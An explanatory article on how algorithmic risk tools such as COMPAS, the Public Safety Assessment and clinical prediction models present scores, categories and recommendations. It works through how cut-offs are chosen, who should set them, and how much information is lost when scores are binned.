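# Categorical Verdicts and Numeric Risk Scores as AI Outputs That People Act On

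## What is the difference between a score, a category and a recommendation?

Courts, hospitals, prisons and welfare agencies use software to estimate risks, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, a patient will deteriorate or a child will come to harm. A person usually makes the decision after reading the software's output, which may be a numeric score, a category such as "high risk", or a recommended action such as "detain". Many tools contain all three, because designers tend to create categories by dividing the scores into ranges, and recommendations by attaching an action to a range. Tools differ in which of these they show the decision maker.

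A tool could report the same assessment of a defendant awaiting trial in four ways: as 7 on a ten-point scale, as 35 in 100, as "high risk", or as "detain". A judge who knows that the scale is a ranking, and whom it ranks, can learn from the 7 that this defendant ranks above most others, but not how often police rearrest people who score 7. The 35 in 100 means that if the court released a hundred defendants like this one, police would arrest about 35 of them before trial. The judge still doesn't know how serious the new offences would be, and has to decide whether 35 is a lot. If the tool reports "high risk", someone has already decided that 35 is a lot, and the judge no longer has the number needed to disagree. If it reports "detain", someone has also weighed the risk against the harm of jailing a person who would have caused no trouble, and the judge sees only the result.

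A *score* is any number that ranks cases by risk. A *probability* is a score that gives the expected frequency of the outcome among similar cases. A *category* is one of a few ordered classes. It becomes a *verdict* when readers get it without its score and treat it as settling what kind of case they have. A *recommendation* names an action. The *cut-off*, which many sources call the "threshold", is the score at which the category or recommendation changes.

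Probation departments in New York State, outside New York City, have used a tool much like the imaginary one. COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment package, ranks people on probation from 1 to 10. Lansing (2012), in *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, followed 16,303 of them for two years. Police rearrested 36.4% of those with a 7, close to the 34.0% rate for the whole group. COMPAS labels a 7 "medium", not "high". It put 34% of the group in its "high" category but recommended high supervision for only 9%, because the recommendation also depended on a separate scale for violence.

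### From case file to decision

Different people control the steps between the data and the decision. Developers usually choose the inputs and the outcome to predict. For the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use before trial, researchers analysed about 750,000 cases and arrived at nine factors to do with age, the current charge and the person's record, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. (APPR, short for Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, is the initiative that supports courts using the tool.)

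The outcome a score predicts needs as much care as its inputs. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a tool that helps child-protection workers in a Colorado county decide which reports to investigate. The tool predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home within two years. Its designers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in the agency's records. But removal is an action by the agency, which is not the same as harm to the child. The page on Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an earlier tool of similar design, nevertheless describes that tool's score as the likelihood of harm.

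Developers also set the weights that turn inputs into a score, and the PSA's weights are public. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that each factor earns points based on how strongly it is linked to the outcome, and that a table converts the totals into two scales from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. For violent arrests, the conversion goes one step further, to a flag that is either present or absent, so a judge reading a PSA report gets scores for two outcomes and a yes-or-no category for a third.

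The agency or an outside evaluator then has to find out what the score means locally. In the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, people who scored 1 on both scales had roughly a 90% chance of success, meaning that they came to court and were not arrested. A county that adopts the tool does not know its own figure until it has used the tool and analysed the results, as APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) calls for validation before use or, if a county cannot do that, after one year, so judges in such a county may spend a year reading scores before anyone has measured what they mean locally.

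Cut-offs then divide the score's fine scale into a few classes, which is called *binning*. Vendors tend to supply default cut-offs, and agencies may change them. In its guide *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009), Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, sets the defaults for the main risk scales at 1–4 for low, 5–7 for medium and 8–10 for high. Northpointe treats the placing of the cut-offs as a matter of local tolerance and tells each agency to find its own "comfort levels". In the company's experience, rural justice systems tolerate less risk than urban ones, and most agencies will probably want a lower cut-off for violence than for reoffending in general.

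Recommendations need a policy as well as a cut-off. The PSA does not itself produce recommendations. A local team, typically including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial staff, draws up a matrix that matches each pair of scores to a level of release conditions. No cell of that matrix may contain "detain", because the law determines who is eligible for detention and APPR intends the matrix only for people whom a judge has already decided to release. The PSA's rules therefore forbid the fourth output in the imaginary case above.

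The last step is the human decision, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is an *override*. Overrides made up 1% of cases in Lansing's New York data, which may mean that officers agreed with the tool or that they seldom questioned it. In its *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as separate kinds of output, and notes that a recommendation becomes a decision when software applies it automatically.

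A score can act as a recommendation even when a person makes the decision. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) compared several displays for clinicians choosing a treatment. One recommended a treatment. Another showed only a risk score for whichever treatment the clinician selected, and highlighted any statistically significant difference from the alternatives. This second display didn't recommend a treatment, but a clinician could infer a recommendation whenever one treatment had a clearly better score.

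### Points, ranks and probabilities

Three kinds of number go under the name "risk score", and a 7 could be any of them.

*Points* are the units a scoring sheet adds up, and they have no meaning outside it. Under the Bureau of Prisons' *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism*, 45 points on the general scale make a man "high" risk and a woman "medium", because the bureau sets separate cut-offs for men and women. Points need not be based on any measured rate. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch agency for student finance scored students for the risk that they were drawing a grant they were not entitled to, using their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) describe the simple set of rules behind those scores in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. Students reached the top category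 by collecting many points, which were not based on a probability.

*Ranks*, such as percentiles and deciles, place a case among other cases. COMPAS's developer sorts a reference group by raw score and divides it into ten roughly equal parts, called deciles. About 30% of the reference group therefore falls in deciles 8 to 10, the "high risk" category, however dangerous the group is. If rearrests fell by half everywhere and the developer redrew the deciles using the new data, the share of people in that category would not change.

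*Probabilities* describe how likely the outcome is, and a person can rank high without having a high probability. Suppose that 20 people in 1,000 will have the outcome and that a tool places 12 of them in its top hundred. The tool does fairly well, because the rate in that group is six times the average, but 88 of the hundred will not have the outcome. Even if a flawless tool placed all 20 in the top hundred, the chance of the outcome in that group would be only 20%.

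A single score on Static-99R, a ten-item checklist for men with a sexual offence on their record, can be reported in several correct ways. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) lists them side by side. A man with 6 points is at about the 94th percentile, and his level is "well above average risk". His rate of sexual reoffending is almost four times that of a man with 2 points, and his estimated chance of reoffending sexually within five years is 17.6%. An evaluator may choose which of these to put in the report, and Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* summarises research on the choice between category, relative risk and rate. The rate was much higher for the top tenth on the COMPAS scale in New York, where police rearrested 64.1% of them, though for any offence and within two years.

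The steps of a rank scale are also uneven. The Colorado child-protection tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a chance of removal below 0.5%, a score of 15 means a 14% chance, and a score of 20 means a 48% chance, so the last five steps add far more risk than the first fourteen. The screen showed the probability in a corner, and the workers knew that risk did not rise evenly with the score. But Grimon and Mills conclude from notes of the workers' meetings that the workers seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score.

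### Calibration, ranking accuracy and the base rate

A stated probability deserves trust only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that the outcome occurs in about 35 of every 100 cases given a probability of 35%. *Ranking accuracy* is a separate property. It measures whether cases with the outcome tend to score higher than cases without it. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If all of a calibrated tool's probabilities were halved, the ranking would stay the same, but the tool would understate the risk by half. If the tool instead gave everyone the average rate, its probabilities would be right overall but would not rank anyone above anyone else.

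Two related measures recur in the research. Psychologists who study alarms use *detection sensitivity* (d′) to measure how well a person or system distinguishes cases with the outcome from cases without it, regardless of the cut-off. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.35 scores 0.42 if the arrest happens and 0.12 if it does not.

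Lansing reports an AUC of 0.71 for New York, which she classes as satisfactory, and finds that actual and expected rearrest rates are close in every decile. But she obtained the expected rates by fitting a curve to the outcomes of the same people, so the agreement shows that rearrests rise smoothly with the decile, not that rates stated in advance were accurate. The fit was also worse for some age groups than for the population as a whole. The scale underestimated rearrest among 16-to-18-year-olds by 6 to 10 percentage points and overestimated it among people aged 44 and over, generally by up to 12.

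Once a cut-off turns the score into a flag, the flag can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a flagged case without the outcome, and a *miss* is an unflagged case with it. Moving the cut-off makes one error rarer and the other more common, so how harmful each error is relative to the other determines where the cut-off should be. The person who receives a flag mostly wants to know the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that have the outcome. This depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that have the outcome.

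A hypothetical tool catches 90% of true cases and clears 90% of the others, and it is used on 1,000 cases in each of two places.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the outcome | 200 | 20 |
| Caught | 180 | 18 |
| Missed | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| All flagged cases | 260 | 116 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 16% |

For a base rate p, the positive predictive value is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)). Equivalently, a flag from this tool multiplies the odds by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, and odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49. The flag is equally informative in both cases, but the starting odds differ. The example assumes that both 90% figures hold when the base rate changes, which no real tool guarantees. Someone who reads 69 in 100 or 16 in 100 can tell which column the case comes from, which is impossible from "high risk"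 alone.

### Arguments for each format

The main argument for reporting a number is that it preserves differences in risk within a category. In New York, deciles 8 and 10 are both labeled "high", but their rearrest rates are 42.6% and 64.1%. A number also lets the user decide how much risk is too much, a decision that in a courtroom belongs to the judge rather than the vendor.

Defenders of categories can point out that child-protection staff have minutes to decide which families to visit, and a category is quick to read. Shared cut-offs also help people treat similar cases alike, an advantage that APPR claims for its matrix. Numbers can also look more exact than they are. The 17.6% for a Static-99R score of 6 comes from ordinary correctional samples, but the same score means 25.7% in the workbook's high-risk, high-need group. The evaluator's choice of comparison group therefore changes the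 estimate by about eight percentage points, while the risk level is the same in both tables. However, *Risk Communication for Offenders* (2009), a research review from Public Safety Canada, found that decision makers liked "low", "moderate" and "high" but did not agree on what they meant. The department advised keeping the words and defining them with numbers.

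## Where should the cut-off lie, and who should choose it?

Decision theory has a short rule for turning the relative harm of misses and false alarms into a cut-off.

### The expected-cost rule

Take a case in which the outcome has probability p. A decision maker who leaves it alone risks a miss, at an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. One who acts risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Acting is the cheaper choice when

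p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the cost of a miss gives p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss. In other words, the odds of the outcome have to exceed the ratio of the two costs. Solving for p gives the point where the choice changes:

cut-off = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Only the ratio of the harms matters, so they can be measured in any unit. The table applies the rule to a defendant with a 35% chance of arrest before trial, with the harm of a false alarm set to 1.

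| Cost of a miss | Cut-off | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of detention | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Release |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.65 | Detain |
| 9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 0.65 | Detain |

Two judges can therefore agree entirely about the risk and still disagree about what to do.

Few people can say offhand how many times worse one error is than another. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, infer the ratio from an easier question about how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one dangerous prostate cancer. A doctor who answers "ten" has a cut-off of 10%, and so regards missing such a cancer as nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy.

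The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a cut-off how bad a miss is taken to be relative to a false alarm. In Lansing's New York data, the rearrest rate was 36.4% in the highest COMPAS decile labelled "medium" and 42.6% in the lowest labelled "high". A department that acted on everyone rated "high" and nobody else would be treating a miss as roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there had deliberately chosen that ratio.

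This short version of the rule assumes that correct decisions lead to no harm, which is seldom true. Surgery harms people who have cancer too, and some die despite it. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, therefore replace the harm of a miss with the benefit of acting when action is needed, which is the harm of a miss minus the harm that remains when the tool catches a true case. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one and 5% for a woman who has surgery she didn't need. The benefit is 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, and the cut-off is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

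A less effective treatment needs a higher cut-off. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. Only people with a heart attack risk above 10% should take it. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the cut-off would be 5%.

Developers often avoid deciding how harmful each kind of error is by choosing the cut-off that produces the fewest errors. But this choice implicitly treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally harmful. For ADNEX, this cut-off is 31%. Among 1,000 women like those in the data, the published figures imply about 49 missed cancers and 89 false alarms at 31%, compared with 8 and 230 at 6%. The higher cut-off produces about 100 fewer errors but more than twice the harm, if missed cancers and false alarms are weighted as Wynants and colleagues assume.

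The Youden index, another popular criterion, adds the share of true cases caught to the share of non-cases cleared. For a calibrated model, the cut-off that maximises it is the base rate. Using it therefore means treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm where the base rate is 10%, and 99 times as bad where it is 1%, whatever outcome is being predicted. *Development and validation of a predictive model for severe radiation-induced esophagitis*, a study of lung cancer patients, uses the index to set a cut-off of about 13%.

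Because the rule compares p with a ratio based on how bad each kind of error is, p has to be a calibrated probability. Points and deciles have to be converted first. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by ten, so that a man with a 40% risk of dangerous cancer is told 4% and declines the biopsy. ADNEX seems to have a milder version of this problem. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the rule puts the cut-off at 50%, yet the fewest errors occurred at 31%. The published table implies that about 60% of the women with predicted risks between 31% and 50% had cancer, so the model understated the risk in that range. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) cites a guarantee from earlier work that acting on a reasonably well calibrated model has at least as high a net benefit as treating everyone or treating no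 one.

### Decision curves

People who evaluate a model usually don't know what costs its future users will have. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and a co-author introduced in 2006, gets round this by calculating how much good the model does at every cut-off that a reasonable user might hold. For a cut-off t, the measure is

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t / (1 − t),

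where n is the number of cases, true positives are flagged cases with the outcome and false positives are false alarms. The last factor is the cost ratio that the cut-off implies, so the result is a number of true cases found, after a deduction for the false alarms.

In the hypothetical study that Vickers and colleagues use, 10% of men with a raised blood marker have dangerous prostate cancer, and a simple test catches 40% of those men and clears 90% of the rest. Out of 1,000 men, the test finds 40 cancers and raises 90 false alarms. At a cut-off of 10%, nine false alarms offset one detected cancer, so the net benefit is 40 − 10 = 30 cancers per thousand men. Doing a biopsy on everyone finds 100 cancers but leads to 900 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of zero. At a cut-off of 5%, nineteen false alarms offset one detected cancer, so the net benefit is about 35 for the test and about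 53 for doing a biopsy on everyone. A man worried enough about cancer to choose the 5% cut-off would do better to skip the test and have the biopsy.

Someone still has to decide which cut-offs are reasonable, though agreeing on a range is much easier than agreeing on a single cut-off. Vickers and colleagues stop their curves at 20%, because they think no patient or doctor should demand a higher risk than that before agreeing to a biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* sets a range of 5% to 30% in advance for sending a sample to an expert, which means counting a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral at the low end and 2.3 times as bad at the high end.

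### Cut-offs set by capacity

Many agencies base the cut-off on how many cases their staff can handle, rather than on costs, and flag that number of the highest-ranked cases. Hello Baby, a programme for parents of newborns in Pittsburgh's county, planned to use a predictive model to choose the 5% of families who would get its most intensive support (Allegheny County, *Childrens Bureau grant application*, 2020). By 2023, families with scores in the top 20% went onto its referral lists (Allegheny County DHS, *Hello Baby Update*). Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, explain why programmes need to prioritise. Maltreatment is uncommon even among families who meet the usual criteria for intensive home visits, so a programme that relies on those criteria has to pay for a great many visits.

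Wheeler's *How wide to make the net in actuarial tools?* describes a case in which even the people ranked highest were low risk. A police department reviewed about the top 1,000 scores in a pool of more than 200,000. Those 1,000 included 30 of the 100 violent cases, so 97% of the people under review were false alarms. That may be tolerable when an analyst only reads a file next, as happened here, but it would not be if the next step were an arrest.

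The risk at a capacity-based cut-off can also change without any change in policy. For example, an office might be able to visit 50 families a month and always choose those with the highest scores. The figures are invented, but the last column follows from the expected-cost rule.

| | Cases | Visits | Risk of the last family visited | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
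| Ordinary month | 1,000 | 50 | 30% | 2.3 |
| Caseload doubles | 2,000 | 50 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Base rate halves | 1,000 | 50 | 15% | 5.7 |

A family with a 35% risk loses the visit it would have had a month earlier when the caseload doubles, and a family with a 20% risk gains one when the base rate halves. If the office's rule were "the top 5%" instead of "the top 50", doubling the caseload would not change the risk at the cut-off, but the office would have 100 flagged families and only 50 visits. For this reason, *Partial VOROS* (2025), which proposes a way to compare classifiers under such limits, treats capacity as a maximum number of alerts.

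*PixSim* (2026), a simulation of fraud in instant payments, compares two ways of setting the cut-off. One policy alerted analysts to the highest-scoring share of payments, and the other used a probability cut-off. Both took account of the queue. With half the usual number of analysts, the share of money lost was 40% under the first policy and 31% under the second, because the first kept sending alerts in both quiet and busy hours and more of them expired unread. At normal staffing, the gap was only about one percentage point.

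The choice of cut-off has to take account of both the consequences of errors and the number of places available. Suppose the office has set its cut-off by weighing false alarms against missed cases. If only 30 families exceed it, visiting 20 more just because places are free does more harm than good by the office's own weighting. If 80 exceed it, there are too few places, and each false alarm takes one from a family that needs it. Wynants and colleagues likewise consider waiting lists a reason to give false alarms more weight. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, adapt net benefit to settings with limited resources.

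Flagging as many people as there are places can also fail when people have to request the service, as Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*. In their example, 100 people have risks spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each requests the service with probability 0.1, or 0.6 after a prompt, and the provider picks at random among those who ask. With 40 places, prompting the top 40% produces only 30 requests. The provider should instead prompt the top 60%, which raises the expected number of true cases served from 21 to 26. With 10 places, unprompted requests would already fill the service, but only about 5 of the people served would be true cases. Prompting the top 30% raises that to 7.1, and prompting the top 40% raises it to 7.0, so in this example the exact cut-off hardly matters when places are scarce, as long as some people are prompted. The choice of cut-off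 mattered more in the same team's simulation based on sepsis alerts at eight New York hospitals, where commonly used cut-offs lost up to 40% of the achievable benefit.

### What risk do people accept?

Harms such as a month in jail have no market price, so researchers have asked judges, jurors and members of the public where they would put the cut-off. Their answers ranged from 1% to practically 100%.

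Monahan and Silver, in *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003), asked 26 judges what risk of violence would justify committing someone to a psychiatric hospital for a short time. The judges chose among five risk classes, and as a group they settled on the one with a 26% risk. Individually, about a tenth would commit a patient with a 1% risk, half would do so at 8% or below, and about a quarter would require 56%. Under the expected-cost rule, a 1% cut-off implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, while a 56% cut-off implies that a false alarm is slightly worse than a miss.

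Jurors set the cut-off even lower. In *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues (2014) surveyed 153 Texas jurors who had just decided whether to civilly commit a man who had served his sentence for sexual offences. They asked whether a given chance of a new sex crime made a man "likely" to commit one. The share of jurors who said yes was 53.6% for a 1% chance, 81.7% for a 15% chance, 97.4% for a 25% chance and 100% for a 50% chance.

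Two features of the study give reason to discount these answers. The questions came in ascending order, which may have encouraged an early yes, and all 14 hearings had ended in commitment, so jurors may have wanted their answers to fit their verdict. Of those who had heard relatively low risk scores in court, 74.4% said yes at 1%, compared with 31.4% of those who had heard high scores, as one would expect if some jurors chose a cut-off to match the verdict. Knighton and colleagues instead read the results as a sign that jurors were responding more to how terrible the crime would be than to its probability. The expected-cost rule does allow a lower cut-off for a worse crime, but a cut-off of 1% still requires that failing to confine a man who goes on to offend be 99 times as bad as confining one who would have done nothing.

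The public seems more lenient about bail. Palo Alto University's *Bail reform* summarises a 2020 survey by Scurich and Krauss, who asked 420 Californians about defendants who might miss court or commit a new crime. The median respondent would release a defendant whose risk was 33% or lower and detain one whose risk was 60% or higher. Individual answers again varied greatly. The risk included missed court dates, which may explain much of the difference from the Texas jurors.

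In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Stevenson and Mayson asked people to compare harms instead of giving probabilities, for example whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Detention harms everyone detained, including people who would not have offended. The fuller version of the rule counts that harm, so its cut-off is the harm of detention divided by the harm of the crime it prevents. Since the median respondent considered a month in jail as bad as an aggravated assault, the cut-off for jailing someone for a month to prevent one is 100%. Stevenson and Mayson note that even in the highest risk group of one widely used tool, police rearrest only 2.5% for a violent offence within a month,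 so a court would have to jail forty such people for a month to prevent one violent offence.

That result depends on counting the detainee's suffering in full, which Stevenson and Mayson think the ban on punishment before trial requires. They suspect that courts give that suffering less weight. Their survey also leaves out the cost of jails and the fear that crime causes, though they expect such omissions on both sides of the comparison.

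### Who should choose?

Developers can work out the error rates at every cut-off more easily than anyone else. But error rates don't show how many false alarms a miss is worth, and Monahan and Silver report wide agreement that the choice is a matter of policy, not science. The agency has a better claim to make policy, because it answers to voters and courts for how many people it detains or visits, and it knows its own staffing. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* argues that hospitals should tie alert cut-offs to their beds and staff as well as to accuracy. Front-line users know the person in front of them. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with young children, who wants to catch any lethal cancer early, with one who dreads invasive procedures, and each may be right to want a different cut-off.

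One argument for a central cut-off is that the people surveyed disagreed widely about where to set it. If half of Monahan and Silver's judges would commit a patient with an 8% risk and half would not, the patient's liberty depends on which judge is sitting. A published cut-off treats like cases alike, and gives critics a number to challenge and an official to hold responsible. It may also make selective use of scores harder. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny cited scores when these helped to justify punitive conditions. Some decisions also leave no time to weigh the consequences. Wynants and colleagues generally prefer continuous risks, but accept that risk groups with an action attached make decisions easier in emergency medicine.

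A central cut-off, however, hides a value choice inside what looks like a finding. A judge who reads "high risk" can't tell whether a miss was counted as bad as two false alarms or twenty, and users for whom these errors have different consequences are worse off following it. The cut-off also determines how many false alarms fall on each racial group, so choosing it is partly a decision about fairness. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* argues that guideline writers favour round numbers because they are memorable and help doctors act uniformly, and that patients bear avoidable risk when the best cut-off lies elsewhere. Experts also don't always agree on a cut-off. Wynants and colleagues note that American heart associations lowered the one for preventive treatment in 2013, and that a national task force then raised it.

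People can also use a category for decisions it wasn't made for. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* presents a model that predicts deaths in neurological intensive care. In a sample from an outside hospital, nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived to discharge. That label could reasonably prompt a second look at a patient, but it could also lead a doctor to limit treatment, and the paper warns against using the cut-off that way. A cut-off is right or wrong only for a particular action, so an agency that sets one centrally has to specify the action too, or set a separate cut-off for each use.

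Scurich and Krauss would let public opinion guide the choice of cut-off, partly because Californians elect their judges. They don't want courts to apply the survey medians mechanically, and the answers varied so much that a large part of the public would disagree with any single cut-off. Still, a median from a representative sample has more democratic legitimacy than a vendor's default.

Legislatures could set the cut-off by writing a number into law, and a few have come close. By Knighton and colleagues' count, six American states interpret "likely to reoffend" as more likely than not, which puts the cut-off for civilly committing sexual offenders at 50%. Other states have refused to name a figure. The highest court in Massachusetts forbade giving "likely" a numerical value, reasoning that the word requires an analysis of context, and North Dakota's highest court wanted to avoid "a contest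 over percentage points". In those states, each judge or jury still has to choose a cut-off in each case, but seldom has to say what it was.

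## How much information is lost when a score is cut into categories?

Cases on the same side of a cut-off get the same label, so a reader who sees only the label can't tell them apart. Statisticians can measure this loss without knowing how the categories will be used, but whether it does any harm depends on the decision.

### Two groups or five

The standard result concerns quantities that follow the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that roughly describes adult heights. Suppose an analyst sorts people into groups by height and replaces each person's height with their group's average. The new figures vary less than the old ones because the differences within groups have disappeared. The share of the original variance that remains is a measure of the information kept. D. R. Cox studied this problem in 1957, and *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power* (Hung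 and Kshirsagar, 1984) connects his result with similar ones from other statistical problems.

| Groups | Best cuts, in standard deviations from the average | Share of cases in each group | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50%, 50% | 64% |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 27%, 46%, 27% | 81% |
| 4 | 0, ±0.98 | 16%, 34%, 34%, 16% | 88% |
| 5 | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 11%, 24%, 30%, 24%, 11% | 92% |

Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, calculated these cuts for engineers who had to convert a varying signal into a fixed number of levels. Wu, Rosa and colleagues (2026) study dairy cattle grading in *Optimal binning of continuous traits*. Using a measure they credit to Cox, they get the same percentages for three, four and five groups, and find that keeping 95% of the information takes seven groups and keeping 99% takes twenty.

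Badly placed cuts lose far more. A common rule of thumb spreads the groups over three standard deviations on either side of the average. With three groups, that puts nearly everyone in the middle one, and Wu and colleagues find that only 3% of the information is left. COMPAS's default cuts, by contrast, put 40% of the reference group in "low" and 30% in each of the other two categories. Dividing a normal variable in those proportions keeps about 78% of the information.

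Flags that pick out a small minority lose more than an even split. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, gives a formula that implies that a two-way split keeps

h² ÷ (p × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of cases on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. Splitting at the average gives 0.399² ÷ 0.25, or 64%. A flag for everyone more than one standard deviation above the average, about 16% of cases, keeps 44%. A flag for the top 7% keeps 27%.

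Cohen, a psychologist writing about research data, expressed the loss as wasted participants. A study of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. If the researchers split one variable at its average, the chance falls to 57%, the same as if they had studied 50 people and kept the full scale.

The loss also depends on the shape of the distribution. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei's *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (2006) gives a median split an efficiency of 65% for a normal variable but only 48% for an exponential one, in which most values are low and a few are very high. Predicted risks can have that shape when the outcome is rare. The best cutpoint for an exponential variable is much higher than the median, and flagging roughly the top fifth raises the efficiency to 65%.

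The same paper warns against searching the data for the cut-off that separates people best. In a trial with 207 liver patients, the "optimal" age cut-off was 45 in a simple analysis and 65 in one that adjusted for other risk factors. With the cut-off at 65, older patients appeared to die at 4.2 times the rate of younger ones. When the statisticians repeatedly chose the cut-off using half of the patients and applied it to the other half, the median estimate was 1.8 times. A developer who searches for the best cut-off and reports results from the same data will therefore tend to exaggerate the difference between "high risk" and "low risk".

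Royston and his co-authors still consider two classes "necessary and sensible" when a clinician has to decide whether to treat, but they object to discarding the numeric scale before the analysis is done. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, add that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups, which agrees with the 88% and 92% in the table.

### What binning does to the Brier score

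Variance kept is an abstract measure, but for calibrated probabilities it translates directly into forecasting accuracy. Take a case whose true probability is p, and suppose the tool reports q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The term p(1 − p) remains even if the tool reports the true probability p, because nobody knows how the individual case will turn out. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for reporting q instead of p. If a category's reported probability is the average of the probabilities in it, the average penalty is the variance of those probabilities. Cutting calibrated probabilities into categories therefore raises the Brier score by the variance within the categories.

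As an example, a tool gives calibrated probabilities for 1,000 cases and flags those above 0.2.

| Probability | Cases | Cases with the outcome | Flagged? | Rate in the flagged or unflagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 20 | No | 0.093 |
| 0.15 | 300 | 45 | No | 0.093 |
| 0.35 | 200 | 70 | Yes | 0.467 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 70 | Yes | 0.467 |

The Brier score is 0.124 with the four probabilities and 0.134 with only the flag and the two group rates. About five-sixths of the increase comes from the flagged cases, because their probabilities (0.35 and 0.70) are much further apart than those of the unflagged cases (0.05 and 0.15). Dividing the flagged cases into "high" and "very high" would remove that part of the increase.

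If the tool gave everyone the base rate of 20.5%, the Brier score would be 0.163. The full scores improve on this by 0.039 and the flag by 0.029, so the flag keeps 75% of the improvement. This percentage is the share of the variance that remains after grouping, the same measure as in the table for the normal distribution. The flag keeps more than 64% here because the cases are already in four clumps and the cut falls in a wide gap between them.

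These figures assume that the reader knows the rate in each group. Someone who knows only that "flagged" means above 0.2 might guess the midpoint of each range, 0.6 for "flagged" and 0.1 for "unflagged". The Brier score then rises to 0.139, so not knowing the rates increases the loss from binning by about half. An agency can avoid this extra loss by printing the observed rate next to the category.

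Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, work out how binning affects any forecasts, calibrated or not. They illustrate this with 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface at points along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than usual. Sorting the forecasts into a few bins raised their Brier score, which was 0.19, by up to 25%.

### When the loss changes a decision

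A worse Brier score does not always lead to worse decisions. Suppose a user in the 1,000-case example considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm. Under the expected-cost rule, this user should act on scores above 0.2, which is also the tool's threshold for flagging. The user therefore acts on the same 300 people whether they see the scores or only the flag. Both produce 160 false alarms and 65 misses, for a weighted total of 160 + 4 × 65 = 420.

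A user who regards the two errors as equally bad should act only when the risk is above 0.5. With the scores, this user acts on the 100 cases at 0.70 and makes 165 errors, of which 30 are false alarms and 135 are misses. With only the flag, the best estimate for a flagged case is 0.467, so the user acts on nobody and makes 205 errors, all of them misses. The user would make the same 205 errors with no tool at all, so the flag doesn't help this user.

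| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | User's cut-off | Cost with no tool | Cost with the flag | Cost with the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 205 | 205 | 165 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 795 | 420 | 420 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 795 | 745 | 595 |

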